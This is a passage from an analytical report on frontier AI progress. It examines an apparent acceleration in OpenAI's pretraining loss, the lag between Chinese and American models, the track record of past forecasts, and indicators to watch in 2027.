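Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines and found a sharp bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14%. Their chart includes OpenAI's newest internal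 model, but they left it out of the fit.

If large training runs produced this jump, developers without enough chips can't easily match it. Much of the progress that Chinese developers matched quickly in 2025 came from reasoning and post-training, which take fewer resources to copy. A company that builds on open-weight models would have to wait for someone to release a better base model.

But the bend may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud in similar terms around March. Applying the research all at once would produce one large jump, after which progress could slow again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4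 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. He also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it had little test data.

A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into greater ability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) made the same point about what loss leaves out when he published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The bend in OpenAI's curve also doesn't show up in the ECI. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*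 (2026). For now, the pretraining data are a reason to expect a larger gap, but not evidence that one has opened.

### How the forecasts have done

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Kimi K3's arrival ten weeks later. The comparison is a little unfair, because K3's best results were in coding and office work, and it was far behind at writing exploits. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven for GLM-5.3. These estimates suggest the low end of Amodei's range was about right and the high end was too long.

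Epoch AI predicted in April that the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years. Eight months later, that prediction still looks reasonable. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, close to but still above the four-month lag that is the smallest for China since 2023. The leaders have since released stronger models.

Forecasts of the frontier's speed have been less accurate. Extrapolating METR's original seven-month doubling time would have underestimated later progress on its tests. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about two times, though the bottom of its range is 1.3. In Naam's data, by contrast, forecasts based on benchmarks have greatly overestimated what AI does in real work.

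A new version of a benchmark can change the apparent lag between developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version in which private or held-out questions make up 60% of the score. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46, which widened the gap to 12 points. The kinds of task also changed, so the use of private questions isn't the only possible reason for the drop. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 60 by early November, which put K3.1 Pro 14 points behind. Anyone who checks a forecast against this index has to compare scores from the same version.

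### What to watch in 2027

Several observations over the next year would help to decide between the two views:

| Observation | Would favour a shrinking lag | Would favour a growing lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on private tests | Below four months for several developers | Above eight months |
| First open match for a new kind of closed model | Within three months | After more than six |
| Time between major Chinese releases | Six months or less, despite the chip rule | Close to a year |
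| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Returns to its slow decline | Keeps falling fast, while capability indices also speed up |
| Leaders' best models | On public sale soon after training | Internal or restricted for many months |
| Developers within a year of the frontier | More than nine, including new ones outside China | Fewer than seven |

The first row should use an average over the whole year, because testing Kimi K4 only in its first week would understate Moonshot's usual lag. Evaluators should also measure the length of the tasks each model can finish, because the capability gap could double during the year even if the lag stayed at six months.
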